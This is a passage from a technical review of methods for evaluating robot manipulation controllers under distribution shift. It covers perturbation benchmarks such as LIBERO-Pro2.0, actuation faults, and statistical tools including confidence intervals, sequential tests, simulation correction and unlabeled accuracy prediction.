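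Changes to the simulated scene can alter the correct action as well as the image. In Fei and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1% to 92.4% with new backgrounds, 85.8% with new lighting, 59.7% with new camera positions and 37.2% when the arm started in a different pose. Newer controllers do better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reaches 87.8% across LIBERO-Plus and 98.2% on the original tasks, although new viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult.

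A small drop in success may mean that a controller ignores the changed input rather than handles the change well. Rewording the instructions reduced success less than most other changes did. Fei and colleagues then deleted the instruction altogether, and OpenVLA-OFT's success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell nearly to zero, so the controller had apparently been ignoring the instructions. Zhou and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they removed the target object and the arm still reached for its usual place. To distinguish controllers that handle changes well from those that ignore them, testers need some changes that should alter the controller's actions and some that should not.

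### Can the altered task still be done?

A drop in performance is evidence against the controller only if success was still possible. To check this, *RoboWits* (2026), a benchmark of improvised problem-solving, had three annotators steer the simulated robot by remote control through 60 randomly chosen tasks, with two minutes per attempt. All 60 tasks proved solvable, so the robot is physically capable of them, but a person may use information that the controller doesn't get.

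*EmbodiedLab* (2026), which tests agents on simulated experiments, applies a stricter check. Its reference solution uses the same public interface and instruments as the agents, without access to hidden values. This difference matters when instructions are vague. Chen and colleagues include a change that makes the instruction ambiguous but keeps the original goal, so a controller could respond reasonably to the new wording and still be counted as failing.

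Testers can still use impossible tasks to check a confidence rating, which should be close to zero on those tasks. But they should report these tasks separately, because including them in the transfer gap would overstate how much the controller got worse.

### Faults in actuation and timing

Some faults reduce a controller's success rate even though the first camera image is the same as in a normal run. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested two such faults on a controller called Cosmos-Policy in *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-Time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies*. Tripling the stiffness setting of a simulated arm's motor control reduced the controller's success rate from 98% to 15%. A downward force of 30 newtons on the arm's tip, roughly the weight of a 3 kg object, reduced it to 9%.

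The tasks were still feasible. Liu and colleagues had the arm make a 30-step test movement before each run, measured its response and used that to correct later commands. Across a set of stiffness, load and delay faults, the correction raised Cosmos-Policy's success rate from 61.0% to 89.7% without retraining. This kind of test can isolate a mechanical cause of failure that photographs can't capture. Because each fault stayed constant throughout a run, though, the results don't show how the controller copes with gradual wear.

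All seven models in Chen and colleagues' study did worse when commands arrived late than when some were lost. At the delays and loss rates tested, they kept an average of 48% of their fault-free success under delays and 70% under losses. Higher loss rates could reverse the order.

### LIBERO-Pro2.0 and changes during a run

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026) tests robot controllers under 22 static changes, which are present before the arm moves, and 20 runtime changes, which begin at a particular stage, such as the approach or the grasp. The static changes include a displaced target, a new camera angle and a fixed control delay. In a runtime change, a person may move the plate after the robot has picked up the bowl, an obstacle may block the path, a camera may cut out, or the object may end up back on the table as though the arm had dropped it.

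The benchmark applies these 42 changes to the 40 LIBERO tasks and leaves out invalid combinations, which gives 1,648 task variants. It reserves two randomly chosen tasks from each of LIBERO's four groups for testing. Those eight tasks supply 335 variants, and the other 1,313 variants are for training. The benchmark's developers checked the variants in six rounds of review. In each round, they watched a controller called π0.5 attempt every variant twice, and they corrected or removed variants that were faulty or impossible. They reviewed 19,776 attempts across the six rounds.

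The developers tested 17 controllers. Success rates of 63.8% to 98.5% on the unaltered tasks fell to between 33.9% and 71.2% under static changes and between 35.3% and 81.8% under runtime changes. The average drops were 32.1 and 26.5 percentage points. Eight of the controllers illustrate how the ranking changed:

| Controller | Unaltered tasks | Static changes | Runtime changes |
|---|---|---|---|
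| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 70.8% | 72.2% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% |
| π0 | 63.8% | 38.6% | 35.3% |

The top five controllers are within 1.4 points of each other on the unaltered tasks but more than 15 points apart under either static or runtime changes. FastWAM is second on the unaltered tasks, but π0.5 beats it under both kinds of change. Most controllers also fail almost completely under some specific changes, which can't be seen in the averages. Under the fixed timing fault, 15 of the 17 controllers succeeded in 5% of runs or fewer, while X-VLA succeeded in 72% and LingBot-VA in 87%. In one group of tasks, an object blocked the place where the controllers had to put something down. LingBot-VA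 succeeded in every run, so the task was possible, but the other 16 controllers failed every run.

Seven static changes have a runtime counterpart, but the two versions often gave different results. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of runs when the container or surface for the object was in a new place from the start, and in 29.2% when it moved during the run. But it succeeded in only 6.3% of runs with a fixed camera offset, and in 60.8% when the camera moved partway through.

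A change late in a run can make the controller's current plan wrong, so the controller has to notice the change and correct its course. But it may already have completed the approach and grasp under familiar conditions. Which effect is larger depends on the controller. π0.5 did better when the container or surface moved during the run (78%) than when it was in a new place from the start (64%), while LingBot-VA did worse. The static and runtime versions of a change may also differ in size and duration. For example, a static camera offset affects every image, while a camera movement during the run may be temporary. The differences in performance therefore don't measure the effect of timing alone.

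In a follow-up experiment, the developers briefly froze the controller's images at the last view before the change. When the camera moved, π0.5 succeeded in 16.3% of runs with live images and 38.8% with frozen ones. Freezing the images should have lowered the success rate if the controller were making good use of new ones, so images from the new angle were apparently worse than old images from the familiar angle. Taking new images more often didn't reliably help either. Averaged over five controllers and five runtime changes, the success rate was 21.6% when the controller carried out its whole planned sequence before taking a new image, 24.1% when it took one halfway through, and 19.2% when it took one after about an eighth of the sequence.

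Pausing the arm after the change raised average success much more, by 19 to 28 points for four of the five controllers, but the disturbances seem to have ended during the pause. When it paused, π0.5 had the same success rate, 93.1%, under ten different disturbances, which is almost its normal rate. These results therefore provide little evidence about recovery from a change that lasts.

A confidence rating made before a run can't reflect later changes, such as an unannounced obstacle, but one that is updated during the run might fall in response.

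### Several changes at once

Real conditions often change together, as when dusk brings both dim light and rain. Suppose the car finishes 90% of its laps normally, 60% in dim light and 60% in rain. If the two changes reduce success independently, each leaves two-thirds of the original rate, so together they should leave 0.90 × ⅔ × ⅔ = 40%. Fei and colleagues use an equivalent test. With s₀₀ as the success rate without changes, s₁₀ and s₀₁ as the rates with one change each and s₁₁ as the rate with both, the combination is worse than independence predicts when

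s₁₁ · s₀₀ < s₁₀ · s₀₁

They tested pairs of six changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs per condition, and found consistently worse results than independence predicted.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports some extreme cases. π0.5 succeeded in about 66% of runs when the object ended up back on the table. Rewording the instruction was harmless by itself, with 94% success, but with both changes π0.5 succeeded in only 17.5% of runs.

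Tests that combine changes need their own feasibility check. When one test changed both the fit between an object and its container and the object's colour, all five controllers scored between 9% and 13%, although none had scored below 69% on either change alone. One task in eight is 12.5%, so the combination may have left only one of the eight test tasks feasible. The reviewed variants contain one change each, so they can't be used to check this. In another test, π0.5 succeeded in about 22% of runs with a blocked destination, but in 74% when the arm was also suddenly displaced. The displacement probably interfered with the trigger for the blockage. Testers could confirm that both changes occurred by logging when each took effect.

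### What had each part already seen?

A test condition can be new to one part of a system and familiar to another, because a controller with a confidence rating has several kinds of earlier data. There is the data that trained the controller and the data that trained the scorer, the program that computes the rating. There is also the calibration set, which turns scores into probabilities, and whatever data the engineers used to choose the threshold for stopping or asking for help. For each test condition, testers should record which of these four had already included it. For the camera-steered car, the record might look like this:

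| Already included? | Daylight | Dusk | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's training data | Yes | No | No |
| Scorer's training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Calibration set | Yes | No | No |
| Data for the threshold | Yes | Yes | No |

Here, dusk is a fair test of whether the controller copes with a shift, but not of whether its confidence rating does. Only fog tests both on a new condition. If engineers adjust the threshold after seeing the fog results, they need another new condition for the next test.

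In some published tests, the test data overlaps, or may overlap, with data used to train or tune the controller. Filos and colleagues tested a version of their controller that asks an expert for help when its uncertainty is above a threshold. They chose that threshold from their analysis of crashes on CARNOVEL and then tested on CARNOVEL, so the test conditions had influenced the threshold, although the controller hadn't been trained on them. Malinin and colleagues guard against this by reserving the labels that mark shifted data for analysis, not for building models. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* warns that its eight reserved tasks may have been in the earlier training data of the controllers it tests.

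Classifying test changes only as seen or unseen in training can be too coarse. Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds: new examples of the changes in their training data, unfamiliar types of change, and faults in the arm's dynamics that training never varied. They allow no tuning on any of the test changes. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* shows why the distinction matters. It retrained π0.5 on examples of ten changes, then tested the same types of change on different tasks. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. The gain shows that the training carried over to new tasks, but it is not evidence about new types of change.

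Fei and colleagues retrained a controller on more than 20,000 altered demonstrations, and its success under the camera changes in LIBERO-Plus rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports that, on its own static changes, the retrained version scored 59.2% overall, compared with 59.3% for the version without this training. With fixed camera offsets, the retrained version succeeded in about 10% of runs and the other version in 14%. The retraining therefore removed most of the drop on LIBERO-Plus's camera tests but showed no sign of a benefit on those in LIBERO-Pro2.0.

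### Are chosen changes a fair sample?

Designers choose these changes because they are easy to simulate or because they expect controllers to fail under them. They don't draw them at random from the conditions a robot will meet in service, so an average over the changes isn't an estimate of the failure rate in use. Of the 22 changes in *LIBERO-MOR*, ten affect vision and two affect the environment, so vision counts five times as much as the environment in the overall score. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) calculates a standard error below one percentage point for each group of LIBERO-Plus tasks, but that precision applies only to the chosen mix of changes.

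Testers can deal with part of this objection by reporting each condition separately. An operator who knows how common each condition is can then calculate an expected success rate,

S = Σ wₖ sₖ

where wₖ is the share of runs in condition k and sₖ is the success rate there. The shares can decide which controller is better. Under the static changes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, Cosmos Policy scored 70.8% with altered sensor data and 4.2% with the timing fault. LingBot-VA scored 35.7% and 86.7%. If a site had only these two problems, Cosmos Policy would be the better choice only if sensor changes made up more than about 70% of the affected runs.

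Sometimes each category's share of the test doesn't affect which controller ranks higher. MolmoAct2 did at least as well as OpenVLA-OFT in all six categories of static change, so no reweighting of those categories would put OpenVLA-OFT ahead. A single failure can also be informative without weights, and repeated failures on a feasible task disprove a claim that the controller can handle a plausible condition, however rare that condition is.

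Reweighting can't account for conditions that nobody tested. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* doesn't vary mass, friction or stiffness, and it represents a dropped object by placing it somewhere within reach instead of simulating the fall. Liu and colleagues' results with stiffness and load show how much a test could miss by leaving out such factors. Operators can look for missing conditions in service records and recordings from new sites, then recreate them as matched tests to find which factor lowers performance.

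## How many trials does it take to establish a drop?

A matched test gives two success counts, and the transfer gap calculated from them is only an estimate. Suppose the camera-steered car finishes 45 of 50 laps in daylight and 38 of 50 at dusk. The observed success rates are 90% and 76%, so the estimated gap is 14 percentage points. Another 50 laps in each condition would probably give different counts, even if the car and the track stayed the same.

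A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a study of automatically generated robot controllers, reports Wilson intervals, which have the endpoints

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The car's true rate is then between 79% and 96% in daylight and between 63% and 86% at dusk. The exact interval, which comes straight from the binomial distribution and errs on the cautious side, is slightly wider, at 78% to 97% and 62% to 87%. With fewer runs, the uncertainty is much larger. Nine successes in ten runs give a Wilson interval of 60% to 98%, yet *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) found that papers on robot hands typically report 10 to 20 real trials per condition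 and no intervals.

The car's two intervals overlap, but this doesn't settle whether there was a drop. That takes an interval for the difference:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For the car, this is 14 ± 14.5 points, or about −0.5 to 28.5. A version built from the two Wilson intervals, which is more reliable for small samples, gives −0.9 to 28.6. The laps are therefore compatible with anything from no drop to a drop of 28 points. The best estimate is still a loss of 14 points, so a finding of "no significant drop" would not be evidence that the car copes with dusk.

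The same uncertainty affects the confidence rating. An average rating of 85% at dusk would be 9 points above the car's observed success rate, but 50 laps are too few to establish that the rating is too high, because 85% is inside the interval for the true success rate.

### Planning the number of runs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real drop of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs in each condition is approximately

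n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the car's true rates are 90% and 76%, n is about 109, or 218 laps in total. With 50 laps per condition, the power is only about 47%, so the test would miss this drop slightly more than half the time. Smaller drops take many more runs to detect, because the formula for n divides by the square of the difference. A fall from 90% to 83% takes about 370 runs per condition. *Physical AI* (2026) gives a similar figure, 356 runs per condition, for telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70%.

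Pairing each altered run with an unaltered one, as in *LIBERO-MOR*, can reduce the number of trials needed. McNemar's test then uses only the pairs whose outcomes differ. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, gives the formula for the number of pairs needed. If the car's outcomes were unrelated within pairs, they would differ in about 29% of pairs and the test would need about 115 pairs, so pairing would not reduce the number of trials. If they differed in only 20% of pairs, 78 pairs would be enough.

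The number of disagreeing pairs can be small even in a large experiment. When *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) compared two robot controllers, 19 pairs changed from failure to success and 8 changed the other way. If the two controllers were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven 5.2% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

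### When no run fails

Suppose the car drives 300 independent laps at dusk without failure. If its true failure rate per lap is q, the chance of this is (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 1%. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. After n laps without failure, this bound is approximately 3/n. A demonstration of 20 laps without failure is still compatible with a failure rate of 14%. One failure in the 300 laps would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and a bound of 0.1% would require about 3,000 laps without failure.

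The bound applies only to conditions in the same proportions as in the sample. If 15 of the 300 laps took place in fog, the failure rate in fog could be as high as 18%. If none did, the laps provide no bound for fog. *Physical AI* cautions that such bounds do not establish robustness to a distribution shift.

### Repeated runs in one scene

These calculations assume independent runs, but testers often repeat a task several times in one scene. Suppose the car finishes every lap on half of all possible tracks and half its laps on the others. One lap on each of 100 tracks would estimate its average success rate with a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. Ten laps on each of ten tracks would double the error to 8.7 points, because the result would depend more on which tracks the testers chose.

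*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which concerns safety tests of language models, gives the standard correction:

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per scene and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same scene. In the example, ρ is one third, so the 100 laps on ten tracks provide only as much information as 25 independent laps. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a more extreme medical case, in which 600 segments of brain recordings, 20 from each person, provide as much information as about 48 independent ones.

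Correlation is especially hard to account for when nothing fails, because testers can't estimate ρ from outcomes that are all the same. If the car's 300 laps came from 30 sessions of ten, each with its own lighting and battery, a cautious tester would count 30 successful sessions. The bound would then be about 10% instead of 1%, and it would apply to the share of sessions with at least one failure.

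The unit to count depends on the claim. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* counts objects when the claim is about unfamiliar objects, and calculates that an interval of ±10 points requires about 93 of them, however many times the robot tries each one. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) simulates factory robots that go from job to job without a reset, so each job starts from whatever state the last one left. It therefore recommends treating the whole run as the unit, or allowing for the dependence between jobs.

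Intervals from resampling also depend on the unit resampled. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement*, resampling scenes gave an interval of 0.12 to 0.82 for a 0.47-point difference between two controllers, while resampling whole tasks gave 0.07 to 0.98.

### Stopping early

Real laps come in one at a time, so testers can check the results along the way. If they use an ordinary test and stop as soon as the drop looks significant, each check adds another chance of a false positive. With ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the overall chance is about 19%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) showed in simulation that a widely used test exceeds its stated error rate when testers apply it repeatedly.

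Their alternative is a sequential test called STEP. Testers choose the total false-positive rate and the maximum number of trials. STEP assigns an equal share of that rate to each trial and computes in advance which success counts justify stopping. Because the shares add up to the chosen rate, stopping early doesn't increase the risk of a false positive.

Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to two real shifts. In the first, a two-armed robot cleaned up a spill. It succeeded in 80% of 50 runs with a towel and mug like those in its training data, and in 28% of 50 runs with a checkered towel and a taller mug. STEP detected the drop after 8 to 13 runs per condition, depending on the maximum number of runs allowed. In the second, a robot put a carrot on a plate, and the testers raised the chance of distracting objects nearby from 20% to 40%. Success fell from 68% to 59%, but 100 runs per condition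 were too few for STEP to reach a decision. If those were the true rates, the testers would have needed to allow up to about 500 runs per condition.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to graded scores, such as the share of a task's steps that the robot completes. Their method, N-SCORE, starts with an evidence value of 1 and updates it after each pair of runs. For a transfer gap, the update is

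new evidence = old evidence × (1 + ξ(r_source − r_target))

where each r is a score from 0 to 1, and ξ, also from 0 to 1, sets how strongly one pair counts. The method can adjust ξ as it goes, but only from earlier pairs. With ξ = 0.5, the evidence grows by half if the source run succeeds and the target run fails. It halves in the opposite case and stays the same if the scores are equal.

The test stops and declares a drop when the evidence reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-positive rate α of 5%. If there is no drop, the evidence doesn't grow on average, and by a theorem called Ville's inequality, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Testers can therefore check the evidence after every pair without exceeding that rate.

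*Beyond Binary Success* tested the method on data from an earlier comparison of two robot controllers, with five simulated tasks and five real ones. These are the total numbers of runs:

| | Fixed number of runs | STEP, success or failure only | N-SCORE, graded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tasks | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real tasks | 500 | 376 | 286 |

N-SCORE with graded scores saved 70% of the simulated runs and 43% of the real ones. Much of this saving came from the grading, since N-SCORE needed slightly more runs than STEP when each run was scored only as a success or failure. On two real tasks, cutting an apple and cleaning up litter, N-SCORE used graded scores to find a difference that no binary test found within 50 runs per controller. These savings are for comparing controllers, but the same test also works for comparing one controller in two conditions.

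A small drop still takes many runs to establish. With the car's success rates of 90% and 76%, and each run scored only as a success or failure, the evidence would take at least 85 pairs on average to reach 20, even with the best choice of ξ. Graded scores might reduce the number of runs needed, but they measure a different quantity. If a car gets less far round the track on its failed laps, its average score drops even if its success rate is unchanged. Testers also need to know whether each run succeeded to check a confidence rating that predicts success.

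Early stopping also affects which intervals testers can report. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that an ordinary Wilson interval loses its coverage guarantee if the results determined when the test ended. Testers should instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remain valid whenever the test stops. Continuous tests of deployed systems use similar methods. All these methods still require independent runs or an adjustment for dependence between runs.

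### Correcting simulated runs with real ones

Simulated runs are cheap, but a simulator may be consistently too easy or too hard. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real runs to correct this. Their method, SureSim, has five steps:

1. Draw a large random sample of situations from the conditions of interest.
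2. Run the controller in a simulated copy of every situation.
3. Choose some of the situations at random and run the controller there in reality too.
4. For each of these pairs, subtract the simulated score from the real one, and average the differences.
5. Add this average difference to the average of all the simulated scores.

With n paired situations and N others that are only simulated, the estimate is

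μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/(n + N)) Σ fᵢ

where Yᵢ is a real score and fᵢ a simulated one. The first sum covers the pairs and the second covers all the situations. SureSim also calculates an interval with guaranteed coverage for small samples.

In one experiment, a robot arm learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and the researchers then tested it with about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. It tried each object from five starting positions and got partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. Each analysis used 60 of these objects, simulated copies of them, and up to 700 more simulated objects. The real scores averaged 0.246 and the simulated scores for the same objects averaged 0.188, so the simulation scored them 0.058 too low on average. All the simulated scores together averaged 0.175, and adding 0.058 gives a corrected estimate of 0.233.

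SureSim's 90% interval was 0.160 wide on average, compared with 0.187 from the real scores alone. SureSim used over 25% fewer real trials than it would have taken to get an interval that narrow without simulation. In a second experiment, with the controller π₀ and about 2,100 extra simulated objects, the saving was just over 20%.

Simulation helps only if it predicts the real scores well enough that the differences Yᵢ − fᵢ vary less than the real scores themselves. When real and simulated scores have the same variance, this requires a correlation above 0.5. In the tomato experiment, the correlation was 0.70, and the variance fell from 0.104 for the real scores to 0.054 for the differences. When Badithela and colleagues tested π₀ with only the three easiest starting positions, it nearly always succeeded and the correlation was −0.05. The variance rose from 0.014 to 0.029, and SureSim did no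 better than real trials alone.

Even with a good simulator, extra simulated runs stop helping once nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines paired results in a related way, using the correlation to decide how much weight to give the simulated results. When Badithela and colleagues tested this approach with few pairs, its intervals appeared to contain the true value less often as they added simulations.

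For a transfer gap, the real runs must come from both the source and the target. A simulator that reproduces daylight accurately may render dusk badly, so a correction based on daylight laps may not work at dusk. Anyone forecasting the gap without target trials needs some other reason to trust the simulator.

### Many conditions, and the worst one

Testing more conditions makes a false positive more likely. If testers check 22 harmless changes with independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 68% chance that at least one will appear to cause a drop. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, but it raises the number of runs needed to detect the car's 14-point drop from about 109 to about 211 per condition.

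An average over many conditions needs fewer runs per condition than a result for one condition does. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, runs each task ten times. For a single task with a success rate near 50%, the uncertainty is about ±30 percentage points, but the average over all tasks is much more precise. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) averages over repeated attempts, tasks and randomly drawn scenes, so its score describes the distribution of scenes rather than a few chosen ones.

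But an average can hide a bad condition, as it did with the laps in fog. In the π₀ experiments, the average score was 0.983 over three starting positions and 0.825 with a fourth included. If the four positions were used equally often, the score at the fourth was about 0.35.

The lowest observed score can also mislead, because it partly reflects bad luck. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that differences between estimated success rates reflect both real differences and the noise of small samples. If a controller has a true success rate of 80% in each of 20 conditions and makes ten runs in each, there is about an even chance that its lowest observed rate will be 50% or less.

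The remedy is to test the apparent worst condition again with new runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* proposes 40 runs per change to rank the changes, then 101 runs with a particular change and 101 without it before claiming that the change hurt. The figure of 101 is based on detecting a fall from 50% to 30%. Nobody has yet tried the full protocol, and its numbers come from calculations rather than experience with robot hands.

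A claim about the worst condition also needs a different test from a claim about the average. To show that the car finishes at least 80% of its laps in every listed condition, testers need a lower bound above 80% in each one. They don't need the Bonferroni correction, because they would wrongly accept the claim only if a condition with a true rate below 80% passed its own test. Each condition still needs enough laps of its own, however good the average is.

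## Can the drop be predicted without trials in the new conditions?

Real laps at dusk take time, and in some conditions they are dangerous. Photographs of the track at dusk are easy to collect, but they are unlabelled, meaning nobody has marked the right steering for each image or knows whether a lap would succeed. Engineers would like to predict the transfer gap using only these photographs, the controller and its labelled daylight data.

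### A bound on the error in new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do on the target. Their model h sorts inputs into two classes, such as "steer left" and "steer right". Apart from a term for sampling error, the bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the error rates of the model h on the target and the source. The divergence d(S, T) depends only on the inputs. Any two models from h's family disagree on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images, and ½d is the largest difference between those two fractions over all pairs of models. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single model in the family could achieve.

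To prove the bound, let h* be the model with that lowest total error. On target images, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on target images than on source images. On source images, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

Testers can estimate the divergence without labels by training a second program to tell source images from target images. Strictly, the program must classify each image by whether a fixed pair of models disagrees on it. If the best such program misclassifies 40% of the daylight images and 40% of the dusk images, ½d is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. With a daylight error of 5% and a λ of 3%, the error at dusk is at most 5% + 20% + 3% = 28%.

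A program can usually tell dusk from daylight by brightness alone. If it does so without error, ½d is 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100% even if the darkness has no effect on the steering. Testers also cannot estimate λ without target labels, so they have to assume that one model could handle both conditions. The bound applies to single decisions on a fixed set of images, so it does not limit the share of laps that fail in a closed loop.

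Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, made the bound less pessimistic. They keep h fixed and search for one rival model that agrees with h on the source but disagrees with it as often as possible on the target, rather than considering every pair of models. The target error is then at most the source error plus the increase in disagreement between h and the rival from source to target, again apart from sampling error. This holds if h's disagreement with the correct answers increases no more than its disagreement with the rival, which is plausible because nobody chose the correct answers to make h fail. But the search may miss the worst rival. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that the bound is then too low, and the true error can exceed it.

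### Why every method needs an assumption

Suppose the target track has a fork with a painted arrow, the arrow points left in every photograph, and the car always follows arrows.

- If the arrow marks the open lane, the car finishes every lap.
- If the arrow marks the closed lane, the car finishes none.

The photographs are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can show which success rate to expect. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved this more generally in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even complete knowledge of the source data and the target inputs doesn't determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target, unless an assumption about the shift fixes how correct answers depend on inputs there.

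The choice of assumption also changes the prediction in ordinary cases. For example, a detector might flag 90% of the source images that contain a pedestrian and 30% of those that don't. If half the images contain one, it flags 60% of all images and its accuracy is 80%. At a new site it flags 84% of images, and the testers have only these flags to work with. If the site has more pedestrians but the detector flags the same shares of images with and without them as before (a label shift), 90% of the images must contain pedestrians, and accuracy has risen to 88%. If the detector's flags and non-flags are instead each as likely to be right as before (a covariate shift), accuracy has fallen to 77%. Garg and colleagues give a similar example in which testers know the distribution of the inputs exactly, and the two assumptions still lead to different error rates.

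*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most estimation methods assume covariate shift. That assumption fails if, for example, the population and the quality of the sensor data change together.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed a simple method called average thresholded confidence (ATC):

1. Run the classifier on labelled source data that its training left out, and record its confidence in each answer.
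2. Choose a threshold so that the share of cases below it equals the classifier's error rate.
3. Run the classifier on the unlabelled target data.
4. Take the share of cases above the threshold as the predicted accuracy.

If the classifier gets 900 of 1,000 daylight images right, the threshold goes just above the 100 lowest confidence values, so that the number of images below it equals the number of errors. If 350 of 1,000 dusk images fall below the same threshold, the predicted accuracy at dusk is 65%. The images below the threshold needn't be the ones the classifier gets wrong, and the confidence values needn't be calibrated. But for the prediction to be right, the number of dusk images below the threshold must also equal the number of errors at dusk.

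Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) can often predict a classifier's accuracy on new data. For a classifier trained on ImageNet and tested on image sets collected differently, ATC's predictions missed the true accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average. Averaging the classifier's confidence missed by 6.0 points, even after a standard correction on source data. ATC did much worse when familiar classes contained unfamiliar members, such as a species absent from the training images. In one such test on living things, its average error was 11.4 points, compared with 4.2 when the members were familiar. In another, on objects, it was 18.3 points.

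Garg and colleagues also analyzed a simple case in which a classifier relies on one dependable clue and one coincidental clue. ATC still predicts accuracy correctly if the coincidental clue becomes less closely tied to the correct label, but it overestimates accuracy if the target data lack the clearest examples of the dependable clue.

ATC can predict a drop in performance only if the rating reflects it, as the two lap ratings from the earlier example show. Rating B was 0.95 on every lap the car would finish and 0.70 on the rest, so the daylight threshold falls between those values. At dusk, 60% of the laps are rated above it, which is exactly the success rate. Rating A was 0.90 on every lap in both conditions, so its values at dusk are no lower than in daylight. A rating that stays high when performance drops under a shift will mislead the supervisor and make ATC's prediction too high.

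Later work has tried to reduce this dependence. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds evidence from a separate, more general model, because estimates based only on the tested model's outputs become less reliable as the shift biases those outputs. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) combines confidence with a measure of how evenly the predictions are spread across the classes. A classifier that puts nearly every image from the new conditions in one class is probably making many errors, even if its confidence is high, although the mix of classes could really have changed that much.

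The accuracy of the prediction also depends on which confidence score is used. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) includes a cardiac imaging test with cases from only the two rarest classes. Thresholding the highest class probability gave an average error of 3.2 points, while thresholding energy, another common score, gave 18.8. Testers without labels from the new conditions can't check which score works better for their shift.

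### Predicting a robot's success from edited images

All these methods estimate the accuracy of classifiers, which give one answer per input. For a robot, testers need to predict the outcome of a whole run. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, do this with a counting rule like ATC's, but they replace confidence with a measure of unfamiliarity. They don't even need photographs of the new condition. Their method, RoboART, has five steps:

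1. Collect camera images from the start of ordinary runs.
2. Tell an image-editing model to add the new condition, for example by putting a person beside the table. The model makes four versions of each image, and a vision-language model keeps the best or rejects them all.
3. Feed each edited image to the controller and read out its internal representation, the numbers it computes from the image before it chooses an action. Measure how far these are from the nearest representations of ordinary images.
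4. Using ordinary images that the controller's training left out, choose a distance threshold so that the share above it equals the controller's ordinary failure rate.
5. Apply the same threshold to the edited images. The predicted success rate is one minus the share above it.

For a controller that normally succeeds in 65% of runs, the threshold flags about 35% of ordinary images. If it flags 80 of 100 edited images, the predicted success rate is 20%.

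Step 3 uses the controller's own representation because a large change in the pixels may make no difference to the controller. Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, measured distance from the pixels alone. They judged brightness changes of up to 40 units, on a scale of 255, to be safe for a simulated car. They also proposed accepting an image only if its colour histogram overlapped with a training image's by more than 0.40. But the overlap was below 0.40 in 14 of the 40 comparisons they list for changes of exactly 40 units, so their rule would often stop the car in conditions they considered safe. They tested the steering only on saved frames, not in a closed loop.

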